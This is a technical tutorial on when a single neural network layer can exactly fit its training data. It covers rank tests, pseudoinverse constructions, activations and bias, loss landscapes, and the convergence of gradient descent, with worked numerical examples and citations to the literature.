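# When a neural network layer can fit its training data exactly: rank, width and the number of samples

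## What an exact fit is, and what to write down before testing for one

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to each sum. Training changes the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to their targets. An exact fit is a setting of the weights at which every one of these outputs equals its target, so the training error is zero. Papers also call this interpolation or zero loss. Whether an exact fit exists depends largely on a few counts, such as the number of examples and the number of trainable weights. For the simplest layers, we can use linear algebra to determine whether one exists before training.

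### A layer and its loss

Petersen and Zech (2025) define a neuron, or unit, in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* as the function σ(wᵀx + b). The input x is a list of d numbers, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed scalar function called the activation. Common activations are the identity σ(z) = z, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) σ(z) = max(z, 0), and the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1.

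A layer consists of several units that receive the same input. Suppose there are n training examples and q units. The inputs form the rows of an n by d data matrix X, the weights form the columns of a d by q matrix W, and the targets form an n by q matrix Y. Leaving the bias aside, the layer's outputs are σ(XW), with σ acting on each entry separately, and the squared loss is

L(W) = ½‖σ(XW) − Y‖²,

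half the sum of the squared differences over all nq entries. Many authors also divide by n, which rescales the loss but does not move the weights at which it is zero.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. When σ is the identity, each difference in the loss is a linear function of the weights plus a constant, so the loss is convex because it is a sum of squares of these differences. Its graph is a bowl or a flat-bottomed trough, and every local minimum is a global one.

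A nonlinear activation usually makes the loss nonconvex. For example, a ReLU unit with a single weight w, trained on one sample with input 1 and target 1, has loss ½ at w = −1, ½ at w = 0 and 0 at w = 1. If the loss were convex, its value at w = 0 would be at most ¼, the average of its values at −1 and 1. The unit fits the sample exactly at w = 1, so conflicting data are not the cause. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) also notes that the squared loss is nonconvex for nonlinear activations even without noise. The loss can still be convex in some cases, such as the same unit with target 0, where it equals ½max(w, 0)².

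With a bounded activation, the loss can have many separate minima. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that a single logistic unit with d weights has ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima for some suitably chosen sets of n examples; ten two-dimensional examples give 25. Their smallest illustration has two samples, input 10 with target 0.55 and input 0.7 with target 0.25. Fitting the first requires w ≈ 0.02 and fitting the second requires w ≈ −1.57, so no exact fit exists, and the loss has two separate minima. The construction depends on this conflict between samples, because they also showed that when an exact fit exists, the loss of such a unit either only rises or stays at zero along any straight line leading away from it.

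### Rank, column space, pseudoinverse and "generic"

A small example illustrates most of the remaining vocabulary. Let σ be the identity, let q = 1, and let X have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that n = 3 and d = 2. For the targets (1, 2, 3), the weights w = (1, 2) are an exact fit. For the targets (1, 2, 4), the first two samples require w = (1, 2), which gives an output of 3 for the third sample instead of 4, so no exact fit exists.

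The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, which equals the number of its linearly independent columns. In the example, the third row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. The rank of an n by d matrix is at most the smaller of n and d.

The column space of X is the set of all vectors Xw, which are the outputs a linear layer can produce on these inputs. In the example, it consists of all triples of the form (a, b, a + b), so it includes (1, 2, 3) but not (1, 2, 4).

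Multiplying the targets y by the pseudoinverse X⁺ gives the weights X⁺y. If exact fits exist, X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a single sample (1, 1) with target 2, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both fit exactly. The pseudoinverse gives (1, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0). If no exact fit exists, X⁺y has the lowest possible loss. For the targets (1, 2, 4) above, it gives w = (4/3, 7/3), with outputs 4/3, 7/3 and 11/3 and a loss of 1/6.

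A statement is true for generic data if the data sets that violate it have measure zero, so that data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. A generic 2 by 2 matrix has rank 2. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) is an exception with rank 1, but changing the 4 to 4.001 makes the determinant 0.001 and the rank 2. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, use a slightly stricter definition, which requires the exceptions to lie among the zeros of some real analytic function that is not zero everywhere. In the 2 by 2 case, the determinant is such a function. Actual data are often not generic. For example, a duplicated image or a pixel that is black in every picture puts a data set among the exceptions, so in practice one has to check the matrix itself.

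### Existence for these targets, existence for all targets, and training

The meaning of "interpolation" varies between authors. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) defines it as the existence of one parameter setting that minimises the loss of every sample at once. This is a property of one data set together with its targets. The three-sample example satisfies the definition with targets (1, 2, 3) but not with (1, 2, 4).

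An exact fit for every choice of targets is a stronger property. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, call a model with a fixed set of inputs solvable if zero loss is possible for all target vectors. Petersen and Zech's definition of interpolation is stronger still. A class of functions interpolates a given number of points only if it can match all targets on every set of that many distinct inputs. With d = 2, a linear layer without bias is solvable for a generic pair of inputs but fails Petersen and Zech's definition for two points. For example, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are distinct, but its output for the second is always twice its output for the first, so it cannot fit the targets 1 and 3.

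Neither property guarantees that training will succeed. The ReLU unit above has an exact fit at w = 1, but gradient descent started at w = −1 never moves because the loss is flat there. Chen and Moore construct zero-loss weights for certain deep networks without using gradient descent, which they warn might fail to find them. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that, for generic inputs, some targets give a wide network a local minimum that is not global. A failed training run is therefore only weak evidence that no exact fit exists.

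### The inventory

Most networks used in practice have at least one hidden layer, a layer whose outputs feed another layer. With one hidden layer of m units, the hidden outputs on the n training samples form an n by m feature matrix Φ. A final linear layer, the readout, combines the hidden outputs into the network's q outputs.

Before applying any test, a reader needs the values in the table below. The last column gives them for a network trained on CIFAR10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

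| Item | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | training examples | 50,000 |
| d | entries in each input vector | 2,352 (28 × 28 pixels, three colours) |
| m | hidden units | 512 |
| q | target values per example | 10, one per class |
| Trained weights | the parameters that training may change | all 1,209,866 |
| Bias | whether each unit adds a constant | yes, in both layers |
| Range of σ | the values the activation can take | zero and above in the hidden layer; any real number at the output |

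The hidden layer has 2,352 × 512 + 512 parameters and the readout has 512 × 10 + 10, for a total of 1,209,866, which exceeds the nq = 500,000 target values. If training could change only the readout, there would be just 5,130 trainable parameters to fit the same 500,000 values.

The bias is easy to forget, but it can determine whether an exact fit exists. Inputs 1 and 2 with targets 3 and 5 have no exact fit of the form wx, but 2x + 1 fits both. Petersen and Zech treat a bias as an additional input that always equals 1. This appends a column of ones to X and raises the effective input dimension from d to d + 1.

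When the activation σ acts on the final outputs, the layer can exactly fit only targets in the range of σ, however many weights it has. A ReLU output cannot equal a negative target, and a logistic output cannot equal 0 or 1, the usual codes for "no" and "yes".

In a single layer with output dimension q, each output has its own column of W, so the fit splits into q separate problems with n targets each. If training also changes a hidden layer, all q outputs share that layer's weights, and the relevant number of targets is nq.

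### Two meanings of "width"

Petersen and Zech define the width of a network as the number of units in its largest hidden layer. In Chen and Moore's main theorems, every hidden layer has the same dimension as the input, and that dimension exceeds the number of samples, so "width" refers to both d and m. For a single layer acting on fixed inputs, d is the number to compare with n.

A statement that is true in one usage can be false in the other. "A layer narrower than the number of samples cannot fit arbitrary targets" is correct for a linear layer without bias if "narrower" refers to the input dimension d, but it is wrong as a claim about networks with a narrow input. For example, with the inputs 1, 2 and 3 (so d = 1) and two hidden ReLU units computing max(x − 1, 0) and max(x − 2, 0), a readout with a bias can match any three targets. For the targets 0, 1 and 0, the network's output is max(x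 − 1, 0) − 2max(x − 2, 0).

A layer with at least n units cannot always fit n samples. If three linear units without bias each receive a single number x, then on the samples x = 1, 2 and 3 each unit can produce only a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Adding units to an output layer adds outputs, each with its own targets to match. Inserting a thousand hidden units with the identity activation and no bias does not help either, because each output is still x multiplied by a constant.

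The input dimension d and the hidden width m both count the columns of the matrix that the trained linear weights multiply. That matrix is X for a single layer and Φ for a readout, so the hidden width is the readout's input dimension. An exact fit depends on how many of the columns are linearly independent. The data usually fix d, but a designer can choose m. The rank of Φ also depends on the activation and the hidden weights, so a large m alone does not guarantee a high rank.

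### Why existence matters

If an architecture can match all targets on n points, then the training loss on n samples always has a minimiser, and a loss that stays above zero suggests a problem with the training procedure. Petersen and Zech warn that if an architecture can interpolate more points than the sample contains, then for any new input and any value, some exact fit outputs that value at that input. We therefore can't infer the error on new data from the existence of an exact fit alone.

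Zhang and colleagues supported this warning with an experiment. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR10 training images with random ones, which removed any relation between image and class, and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The figures below are for training without weight decay, random cropping or other explicit regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
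|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Test accuracy fell to the level of guessing among ten classes, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to converge on them sooner than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images lie further apart and are easier to separate. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

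These results come close to exact fits, in the sense of zero squared loss, but don't establish them. Accuracy requires only that the correct class receive the largest output, which can happen when the squared loss is above zero. The network with one hidden layer also misclassified about 330 of its 50,000 training images. Success on random labels is evidence that a network can fit typical labels, but it doesn't prove that the network can fit every possible set of labels.

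Whether an exact fit exists also affects the speed of training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, picks a sample or a small batch at random and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample or batch. If a model has one weight w and two samples, both with input 1 and with targets 1 and 3, the best weight is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the next step from there moves w to 1.9 or 2.1, depending on which sample SGD picks. If both targets are 2, each sample's gradient is zero at w = 2, so SGD stays there.

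For smooth convex losses, the *Handbook* puts numbers on the difference. After T steps of constant size γ, if γ is small enough, the expected excess loss at the average of the weights visited is at most

D²/(γT) + 2γv,

where D is the initial distance from a minimiser and v is the variance of the individual samples' gradients at that minimiser. An exact fit makes v zero, and the bound shrinks like 1/T. Otherwise a constant step leaves an error floor in the bound, and shrinking the step to remove it slows the rate to 1/√T.

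*The Power of Interpolation* (Ma, Bassily and Belkin, 2017) proves a still faster, exponential rate, at which SGD takes a number of steps comparable to gradient descent on the full data set. The theorem also assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. A linear layer with more input dimensions than samples violates that assumption, because some changes to its weights leave its outputs on all the training samples unchanged. The rate still holds for such a layer if SGD starts from zero, because the weights then stay in the span of the inputs, and the loss curves upwards in every direction within that span.

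*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) gave a 1/√T rate for the final weights, rather than their average, at one standard constant step size. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) improved this to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size below the usual stability limit. Such theorems assume an exact fit, so anyone applying them has to establish by other means that one exists. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (2026), for example, lists the exact fit as a separate assumption, next to convexity and smoothness. For a linear layer with squared loss, convexity and smoothness hold automatically, so only the exact fit remains to be checked.

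## One layer with at least as many input dimensions as samples: testing for an exact fit and constructing it

A linear layer with one output and no bias fits its n samples exactly when some weight vector w solves Xw = y, a system of n equations in d unknowns. For a given y, such a w exists if and only if y lies in the column space of X. We can check this by appending y to X as an extra column. The rank stays the same if an exact fit exists and rises by one if it doesn't.

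### The rank test

The layer can fit every possible y if and only if the column space of X contains all vectors of length n. The dimension of the column space is the rank of X, so this condition is the same as rank X = n. The rank can't exceed d, so d ≥ n is necessary.

Having d ≥ n does not guarantee an exact fit, because the inputs may be linearly dependent. If one input is a linear combination of the others, every linear layer gives it the same combination of their outputs, however large d is. Chen and Moore note that the targets a linear layer can fit exactly on such inputs have measure zero among all targets. Generic inputs with d ≥ n are linearly independent, so they have rank n.

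When rank X = n, the n by n matrix XXᵀ is invertible, and this gives a formula for the minimum-norm solution. Chen and Moore derive it by minimising ½‖w‖² subject to Xw = y. Setting the derivative of ½‖w‖² − λᵀ(Xw − y) with respect to w to zero gives w = Xᵀλ. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀλ = y, and therefore

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

When X has rank n, the matrix Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse X⁺. Multiplying the formula by X gives y for any y, which also proves that rank n is enough for an exact fit.

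Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector v with Xv = 0. These vectors form a subspace of dimension d − n, so the exact fit is unique if d = n, and the exact fits form a line if d = n + 1. With q outputs, each column of W has its own d − n free dimensions, for a total of q(d − n). For example, if a layer has ten outputs and the data consist of 100 linearly independent inputs with 784 entries each, the exact fits form a 6,840-dimensional family.

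Chen and Moore's Proposition 1 adds a third equivalent condition, on the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all training outputs with respect to all weights. For linear regression, the proposition states that the model is solvable exactly when X has rank n, and also exactly when the Jacobian has rank n. The two rank conditions are the same because the output xᵢᵀw has derivative xᵢ, so the Jacobian is X itself. With a nonlinear activation, the Jacobian changes with the weights, so its rank has to be considered separately.

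### Pulling the targets back through the activation

An activation acts on each entry of XW separately, so we can undo it before solving for the weights. If Z is a matrix with σ(Z) = Y, then any W that satisfies XW = Z is an exact fit. This leads to a procedure:

1. Check that every target lies in the range of σ. If one does not, there is no exact fit.
2. For each target y, find a preimage, a number z with σ(z) = y. Collect these numbers in a matrix Z = σ⁻¹(Y).
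3. Compute the rank of X. If it is n, an exact fit exists.
4. Set W = X⁺σ⁻¹(Y).

If the rank in step 3 is below n, these particular targets may still have an exact fit. The test is whether [X, Z] has the same rank as X. If σ is strictly increasing, each target has only one preimage, so an exact fit exists if and only if the ranks are equal. For other activations, one choice of Z may fail this test while another passes.

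The table gives the entries needed for some common activations. The last column matters for training, as explained below. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, here 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero as ReLU does.

| Activation | Targets in range | Preimage of y | Lower bound on the slope σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | all | y | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | all | y if y ≥ 0, 10y if y < 0 | 0.1 |
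| Logistic sigmoid | 0 < y < 1 | ln(y/(1 − y)) | none above 0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | −1 < y < 1 | ½ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)) | none above 0 |
| ReLU | y ≥ 0 | y if y > 0, any number up to 0 if y = 0 | 0, for all negative z |

Chen and Moore's Proposition 2 generalizes the construction. Their model computes a vector Wx + b with d entries, and a fixed function σ maps the whole vector to a single number. If σ takes every real value and X has rank n, the model is solvable. To prove this, they choose for each target yᵢ a vector that σ maps to yᵢ, stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix, and solve a linear system for W with b = 0. An ordinary unit is the special case in which σ depends on only one entry of the vector. The logistic sigmoid has a bounded range, so step 1 of the procedure replaces the assumption that σ takes every real value.

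A function of two entries can also overcome a limited range. A single ReLU unit can't output a negative number, but max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0) takes every real value. To fit a target y with this combination, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, require the first unit to output max(y, 0) and the second to output max(−y, 0). Both requirements reduce to linear systems with the same matrix X, so rank n is again enough for arbitrary targets.

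ReLU differs from the other activations in the table because a zero target has many preimages. Choosing the preimage 0 for every zero target gives an exact fit, but usually not the one with the smallest norm. The minimum-norm fit minimises ½‖w‖² subject to xᵢᵀw = yᵢ for the positive targets and xᵢᵀw ≤ 0 for the zero targets. This problem is convex even though the loss is not. Lai and colleagues proved that its solution is also the minimum-norm linear fit to a subset of the samples. The subset includes every sample with a positive target, but there is no explicit formula for which zero-target samples it includes.

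A data set from *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) shows the difference. The inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The positive targets force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. Using 0 as the preimage of the zero target gives the weights (5, −1, 1), whose squares sum to 27. The inequality only requires the third weight to be at most 1, so (5, −1, 0) is also an exact fit, and its squares sum to 26.

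Zero targets also enlarge the set of exact fits. If X has rank n and p of the targets are positive, the exact fits of a ReLU unit form a region of dimension d − p, compared with d − n for a strictly increasing activation. In the example above, d − n = 0 and d − p = 1, and the exact fits are the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1.

### A sigmoid unit on two samples, then three

A logistic unit without bias can exactly fit the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to the targets 0.8 and 0.3. Both targets lie between 0 and 1, so they have preimages under the logistic function, ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 and ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.847. Neither input is a multiple of the other, so the input matrix has rank 2 and some weight vector maps the two inputs to these preimages.

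To find it, compute XXᵀ, which has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so λ ≈ (1.2066, −1.0270). Multiplying by Xᵀ gives

w ≈ (1.2066, −1.0270, 0.1797).

The first and third weights add up to 1.3863 and the second and third to −0.8473, as required. Since d − n = 1, the exact fits form a line, with direction (1, 1, −1). Adding 0.1797 times this vector to the weights gives (1.3863, −0.8473, 0), which is simpler to read, but the squares of these weights sum to 2.640 instead of 2.543.

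Adding a third input, (1, 1, 2), gives three samples in three input dimensions, so d ≥ n still holds. But the new input is the sum of the other two, so the rank remains 2. Any weights that fit the first two samples give the third a weighted sum of 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539, so the unit outputs 12/19 ≈ 0.632. All the exact fits found above still work if the third target is 12/19, but no exact fit exists for any other target.

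Changing the third input to (1, 1, 2.001) raises the rank to 3, and an exact fit then exists for every target between 0 and 1. But for a third target of 0.5, the weights have to be about (540, 538, −539). The third input is almost equal to the sum of the other two, so separating them takes very large weights.

The smallest singular value of X measures how close a matrix of rank n is to losing rank. It is the largest number s for which ‖Xᵀv‖ ≥ s‖v‖ for every vector v with n entries, and it is above zero exactly when rank X = n. In the two-sample example s = 1, and adding the third input (1, 1, 2.001) lowers it to about 0.00033. Software determines rank by counting the singular values above some tolerance, so it helps to check s as well as the reported rank.

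### The effect of a bias

Adding a bias b is equivalent to adding a column of ones, written **1**, to X, so we can replace X by [X, **1**] in each of the tests above. The layer can fit any targets in the range of σ if rank [X, **1**] = n, which requires n ≤ d + 1.

Adding a bias makes an exact fit possible in the three-sample example. With the column of ones, the inputs become (1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 1). The third is no longer the sum of the other two, because its last entry is 1 and not 2. The rank is therefore 3, and the weighted sum on the third sample is 0.539 − b. For a third target of 0.5, whose preimage is 0, we need b ≈ 0.539.

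A bias doesn't help if the column of ones is a linear combination of the columns of X. This happens, for example, when X has one column for each category, with a 1 in the column for the sample's category and 0 in the rest. These columns add up to the column of ones.

If X alone has rank n, an exact fit doesn't need the bias, but including it adds one free dimension to the set of solutions for each output. Chen and Moore choose the biases arbitrarily, subtract them from the targets of a linear layer and solve for the weights. If the layer has an activation, we subtract the biases from the preimages of the targets. Using the pseudoinverse of [X, **1**] instead gives the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases.

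*Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) describes all the outputs that a ReLU layer with a bias can produce on fixed inputs. These outputs form a closed cone (a closed set that contains every positive multiple of its members) of dimension q · rank [X, **1**]. For one output and rank n, the cone has dimension n, the same as the space of all targets, but it contains no vector with a negative entry, so counting dimensions can't replace the range check.

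### Why a full-rank layer has no bad stationary points

The construction finds an exact fit without training. The same rank condition makes the loss easier to minimise by gradient descent if the activation's slope is never zero.

To find the gradient of the squared loss L, write zᵢₖ for the weighted sum of unit k on sample i. The weight Wⱼₖ affects the loss only through z₁ₖ, …, zₙₖ, and the derivative of zᵢₖ with respect to it is xᵢⱼ. By the chain rule,

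∂L/∂Wⱼₖ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ σ′(zᵢₖ)(σ(zᵢₖ) − yᵢₖ).

In matrix form this is

∇L = Xᵀ[σ′(XW) ⊙ (σ(XW) − Y)],

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each entry in the square brackets is the error of one output multiplied by the slope of the activation there.

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so Xᵀ multiplied by the matrix in brackets is zero. If X has rank n, the n columns of Xᵀ are linearly independent, so the matrix in brackets must itself be zero. Its entries are the products of slope and error, so if σ′ is never zero, every error is zero. Every stationary point is then an exact fit, and there are no local minima with a positive loss.

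In *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Hein (2017) prove a version of this with a bias, for smooth, strictly increasing activations and a wide class of losses. Their theorem generalises a 1992 result by Gori and Tesi and covers deep networks, with an extra condition on the weights of the later layers. A single layer has no later layers, so only the condition rank [X, **1**] = n remains. This condition limits the number of samples to d + 1, which Nguyen and Hein call "very restrictive in practice". A layer acting directly on the 2,352 pixel values of the CIFAR10 inputs described earlier could satisfy the condition for at most 2,353 of the 50,000 images.

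The rank condition is essential. In the two-sample example of Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, a logistic unit has two separate minima, but the input dimension is 1, so the rank is also 1.

Chen and Moore reach the same conclusion through the Jacobian. For a single unit, row i of the Jacobian is σ′(xᵢᵀw)xᵢ, which is row i of X multiplied by a number. If none of these numbers is zero, the Jacobian has the same rank as X. Their Proposition 3 extends this to a function σ of a whole vector, assuming that its gradient is never zero. Row i of the Jacobian then contains the products of each entry of σ's gradient at sample i with each entry of xᵢ. Suppose that a linear combination of the rows with coefficients c₁, …, cₙ were zero, with cₖ ≠ 0. Some entry of the gradient is nonzero at sample k, and the columns of the Jacobian for that entry would give a linear combination of the inputs that equals zero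 but has a nonzero coefficient on xₖ, which is impossible when X has rank n.

Chen and Moore show in their Proposition 4 that the converse fails for such functions. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1. With W equal to the identity matrix and no bias, the function σ(z) = 2z₁ − z₁²/2 + (z₁ − 1)z₂ has gradient (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. The rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), which have rank 2. An ordinary unit's Jacobian only rescales the rows of X, so its rows can't be independent when the inputs are dependent.

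### From no bad stationary points to a rate

Gradient descent can fail to reach zero loss even when there are no other stationary points. A logistic unit with input 1 and target 2 has a full-rank Jacobian at every weight and no stationary points. Gradient descent increases the weight forever while the loss approaches ½. To guarantee convergence to zero loss, we need a lower bound on the size of the gradient.

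Suppose that |σ′(z)| ≥ c for all z, with c > 0. Let E = σ(XW) − Y be the matrix of errors and M = σ′(XW) ⊙ E, so that ∇L = XᵀM. Applying the definition of s to each column of M gives ‖XᵀM‖² ≥ s²‖M‖². Each entry of M is at least c times as large as the corresponding error, so ‖M‖² ≥ c²‖E‖². Since ‖E‖² = 2L, we obtain

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2c²s²L.

This is an example of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves it for a layer with a leaky ReLU activation, where c is the smaller of the two slopes. The inequality holds except where some sample's weighted sum is exactly zero, because leaky ReLU has no derivative there. The paper states the condition on X as "full rank", but the proof requires rank n, so it does not cover data sets with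 more samples than dimensions.

In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖² per unit of time. The inequality then implies

L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2c²s²t),

so the loss shrinks exponentially. For the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where s = 1, the bound is L(0)e^(−2t) with the identity activation and L(0)e^(−0.02t) with the leaky ReLU in the table.

A nearly dependent input makes convergence very slow. Consider a linear layer trained on those two inputs and (1, 1, 2.001). Its largest singular value is about 3, which suggests a step size of about 1/9. Each step then multiplies the part of the error associated with the smallest singular value, s, by 1 − s²/9. Reducing that part to about a third takes some 81 million steps, whereas the pseudoinverse gives the exact fit directly.

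When training succeeds, it can end at the same weights as the construction. The gradient for one unit is a combination of the inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to all of them. Vardi and Shamir used this to show that, for a strictly monotonic activation, if training with very small steps converges to an exact fit, it converges to the one closest to its starting weights. If training starts from w = 0, that fit is X⁺σ⁻¹(y). For the sigmoid unit on two samples, this training would therefore end at the weights (1.2066, −1.0270, 0.1797).

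### ReLU and inactive samples

A ReLU unit is inactive on a sample when its weighted sum is zero or negative. Its output is then 0, and its slope is also 0 by the usual convention, so the sample's entry in the square brackets of the gradient is zero whatever the error is. Lai and colleagues point out that, at a stationary point, the unit is therefore either inactive on each sample or fits it exactly. If the unit is inactive on a sample with a positive target, the loss is above zero.

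This can happen even when X has rank n and all targets are positive. Lai and colleagues proved it for pairs of samples whose inputs point in partly opposite directions. For example, the weights (1, 1.5) fit the inputs (1, 0) and (−½, 1) when both targets are 1. But if gradient descent starts from (−0.1, 0.05), the weighted sums are −0.1 and 0.1. The unit is inactive on the first sample, so only the second contributes to the gradient. The weights therefore move in the direction (−½, 1), which pushes the first weighted sum further below zero. With small steps, gradient descent converges to (−0.46, 0.77), where the outputs are 0 and 1. The loss there is ½, and no small change to the weights can lower it.

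A randomly initialized unit is typically inactive on about half the samples. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, a unit that began inactive on a sample with a positive target stayed inactive on it. They also proved that if the unit starts slightly active on every sample, then with high probability over random inputs, it stays active on the samples with positive targets and becomes inactive on those with negative targets. The result is the best fit a single ReLU unit can achieve. The unit fits the positive targets exactly and outputs 0 for the negative ones, so the fit is exact if all the targets are positive.

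However, the theorem requires far more than d ≥ n. When all input entries are independent with the same variance, d must be at least a constant times n², and even larger if the targets differ greatly in size. The starting weights are X⁺ε for some vector ε of small positive numbers. Anyone who can compute them can also compute X⁺y, which fits positive targets exactly, so the result is mainly useful for understanding how training behaves.

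Training may reach an exact fit that is not the minimum-norm one. In the data set of Vardi and Shamir described above, training from zero ends near (5, −1, −0.04) rather than at the minimum-norm fit, (5, −1, 0). While the unit is active on the third sample, the error on that sample drives the third weight below zero. Once the unit becomes inactive on that sample, the weight stays negative.

Unlike a single unit, a network with many hidden units may have some units active on a sample even when others are inactive. Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2022), in *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees*, use this idea for linearly independent inputs by showing that enough units keep a slope away from zero on each sample. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) has a gradient bound similar to the one above, but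 with the smallest singular value of an activation matrix in place of c. That value changes during training, so the proof must also show that it stays above zero.

### Sigmoid units and saturation

The slope of the logistic sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is never zero, so a full-rank sigmoid layer has no bad stationary points. But the slope has no positive lower bound. It is ¼ at z = 0 and about 0.000045 at z = ±10, where the unit is saturated, meaning its output hardly changes with its weighted sum.

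If an exact fit w* exists, saturation can slow training but not block it. Write zᵢ and zᵢ* for the weighted sums of sample i at w and w*. Then

∇L(w)ᵀ(w − w*) = Σᵢ σ′(zᵢ)(σ(zᵢ) − σ(zᵢ*))(zᵢ − zᵢ*).

Because σ is increasing, the last two factors of each term have the same sign, so the sum is never negative. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore never moves farther from w*. Each weighted sum stays within a bounded distance of zᵢ*, and the slope has a positive minimum c on that range. If X has rank n, the inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2c²s²L then holds along the whole path, and the loss shrinks exponentially. *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (2021) also proves an exponential rate for gradient descent on a sigmoid unit that can fit its targets exactly.

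The rate can still be extremely low. Suppose a unit has one sample with input 1 and target 0.8. At w = 0 the gradient is −0.075, but at w = −10 it is only about −0.000036. With a step size of 1, gradient descent takes more than 27,000 steps to get from −10 to 0.

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Beyond Convexity*, avoid such plateaus by dividing the gradient by its length, so that every step covers the same distance. In the example, steps of length 0.1 take the weight from −10 to 0 in 100 steps. This works because the gradient's direction remains informative even where the gradient is tiny. For inputs of length at most 1 and an exact fit w* of length at most W, they showed that wherever the loss exceeds ε, the negative gradient points towards every point within ε/e^W of w*. Their bound on the number of steps grows like e^(2W)/ε², so it is weak when the exact fit has large weights.

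Targets close to 0 or 1 require large weights, since the preimage of 0.999 is 6.9 and that of 0.999999 is 13.8. These targets also put the exact fit in a saturated region, which slows the last stage of training regardless of the starting weights. Near an exact fit with a single input of 1, each step of size 1 reduces the error by a fraction of about σ′(z*)², which is about 6% for a target of 0.5 and about one part in a million for a target of 0.999.

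## One layer with more samples than input dimensions: why an exact fit generally fails, and the exceptions

When n exceeds d, the rank of X is at most d, so its column space has at most d dimensions within the n-dimensional space of targets. For n = 3 and d = 2, the column space is at most a plane, which has no volume. In general, the targets that a linear layer can fit exactly have measure zero among all targets. If the targets are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one they have no exact fit, even if n exceeds d by only one.

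An exact fit generally fails because a linear layer's outputs satisfy every linear relation among its inputs, and the targets generally do not. For example, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 satisfy 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. The layer's outputs satisfy the same relation, so it can fit only targets with y₂ = 2y₁. In general, n inputs of rank r satisfy n − r independent linear relations, and the targets must satisfy all of them for an exact fit to exist.

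### The size of the leftover error

If no exact fit exists, the weights X⁺y still give the lowest loss. Their outputs XX⁺y form the point of the column space closest to y, so the least possible squared error is

‖y − XX⁺y‖²,

the squared length of the part of y perpendicular to the column space. The loss L is half of this.

The smallest case has one weight and two samples, for example inputs 1 and 2, both with target 1. The best weight is (1·1 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.6, which gives the outputs 0.6 and 1.2. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.1. Adding a bias removes the error, because w = 0 and b = 1 fit both samples.

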